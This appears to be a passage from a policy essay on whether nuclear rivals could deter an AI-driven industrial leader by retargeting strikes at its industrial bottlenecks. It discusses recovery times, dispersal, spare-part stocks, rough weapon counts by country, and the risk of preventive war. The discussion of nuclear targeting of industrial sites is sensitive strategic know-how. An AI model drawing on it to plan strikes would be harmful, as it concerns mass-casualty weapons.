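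Uncertainty about the leader's recovery helps the rival. No country can rehearse recovering from a nuclear war, and the results of Cold War models of similar attacks on fuel supplies ranged from near-complete recovery in five years to collapse. The leader would have to rely on being right about its growth rate, its stocks and its list of bottlenecks. To deter it, a rival would only have to make that look too risky, which is much easier than guaranteeing a long delay.

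The leader would also have to recover before other countries overtook it. Binder observes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. Suppose that the leader and a neutral country start out equal and both double every year. If an attack leaves the leader with 4 percent of its capacity, it needs 4.6 years to return to its prewar level, and by then the neutral country is 25 times as large. If both grew faster, the leader would recover sooner, but the neutral country would also grow more each year and would still be 25 times as large when the leader recovered. A quick recovery would therefore protect the leader's position only if every other country with fast-growing industry had suffered about as much damage or was content to remain neutral.

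### When retargeting would work

An attack on cities that destroys half of a country's industry sets back an economy growing at 10 percent a year by about seven years, but an automated one by only a year, so automation saves the leader about six years. Retargeting cancels that advantage if it raises the delay to about seven years again. In the example, this requires 400 weapons that survive and get through, 200 sites that the rival can find, and a three-year bottleneck that the leader has not prepared for.

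If the leader has stocks of the scarce part, the delay falls to 4.6 years. If it has no stocks but has dispersed its industry to 2,000 sites, the delay is 3.25 years. In both cases the leader keeps part of its advantage. A leader with both stocks and dispersed industry would lose only about three months of growth, plus the time it needed to build new plants. The rival would then have done better to keep its weapons aimed at cities.

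Rivals would differ in their ability to attack an AI leader's means of recovery. According to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, even a large American lead in AI would probably not overcome China's deterrent, because China has an AI industry that could respond. The essay considers Russia more vulnerable in the long run, since it cannot compete in AI, and small nuclear powers more vulnerable still. But Russia may be better placed to attack recovery than this ranking suggests, because it already has enough deployed warheads to cover a few hundred sites and still threaten many cities. China has fewer warheads but more capacity to build weapons and to work out which American plants matter. A small nuclear power might spare thirty weapons for an undefended bottleneck, but not the hundred that a defended one might require.

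Retargeting would also become less effective if the leader's industry spread faster than its rivals' arsenals grew. A rival that expected this would have a reason to attack while it still had enough weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war as a danger of a race to build highly capable AI, particularly if the leader cannot credibly promise not to dominate the others. Dispersed factories and growing stocks of spare parts could make that promise harder to believe, even if the leader intended them only to help it survive an attack.
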